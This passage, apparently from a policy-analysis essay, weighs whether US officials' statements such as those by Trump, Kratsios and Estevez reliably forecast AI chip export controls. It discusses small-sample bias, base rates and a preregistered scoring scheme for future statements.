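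| Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot over servers in Thailand, July 2026 | Senior White House official | High about the problem, with no promised rule | 4 months | Yes, tighter |

Trump's statement on the H200 is the clearest example of a speech predicting policy, because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) soon put it into effect. A reader who assumed that race rhetoric meant tighter controls would have expected the opposite.

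Controls changed within about four months after each of the four statements by Estevez, Sullivan, Trump and Kratsios. The advisory bodies and outsiders spoke earlier but were less often right. The NSCAI's report is the only statement in the table that gave more than a year's notice of a particular kind of control. If this pattern is real, a rival usually has to choose between a reliable warning that comes late and an early one that is more likely to be wrong.

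Four successes out of four are weak evidence that officials' statements reliably predict controls. If a control followed such statements only half the time, four successes in a row would still occur one time in 16. The sample also favours successes, because Kratsios's accusation attracted attention partly after a matching rule appeared. Grabo warns that studies made after the event look more accurate than they should if they omit the irrelevant and misleading material analysts faced at the time.

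The table could easily have included less successful statements. Howard Lutnick's "addicted" remark of July 2025, for instance, looks wrong with a three-month time limit, because the government tightened its controls that September, but with a six-month limit one could count the H200 rule as a success.

Scorers might disagree about what counts as a new control. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November 2026 rule as bringing remote access into line with its existing limits on shipments. A scorer who accepted that description might record the rule as an update of an old policy to fit new technology rather than a change of direction.

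The hardest number to estimate is how often officials make specific statements when no control is coming. The example put it at 4 per cent of years, or one such statement in 25 years without controls. American race talk about AI is only about nine years old, and controls have tightened in most of those years, which leaves too few other years to tell whether the true figure is 4 or 8 per cent. At 8 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 5, and the estimate after the official's statement from 71 to 56 per cent.

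Deciding in advance which statements to record would produce better evidence. Before each year begins, a researcher could commit to recording every public statement by certain officeholders that names a class of chips, a type of equipment or a sum for a state AI programme. The researcher would also write down what kind of policy would count, in which direction and within how many months. Someone else could then score the results, so the person who chose the statements would not also judge them.

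The list would have to treat one coalition's speeches as a single campaign and include periods when nobody made a qualifying statement. Without those periods, the list could not show whether controls were more common after statements than after silence.

Grabo's colleagues kept lists of possible preparations for war so that they would know what to look for before a crisis. She found that the political entries, such as "a general hardening of foreign policy", tended to be fewer and vaguer than the military ones. A list for AI would have the same weakness if it included an entry such as "more race rhetoric", which two observers could score differently.

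Even a careful list of statements would take years to become useful. If policy followed 15 of 30 independent statements, the success rate would be 50 per cent, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Major controls are rare, so fewer than 30 statements would probably concern them. Smaller measures, such as adding companies to the restricted list, would provide more cases, but officials may announce them differently. A success rate measured under one group of officials also might not apply once others take over the rules, as the Treasury did in 2026.
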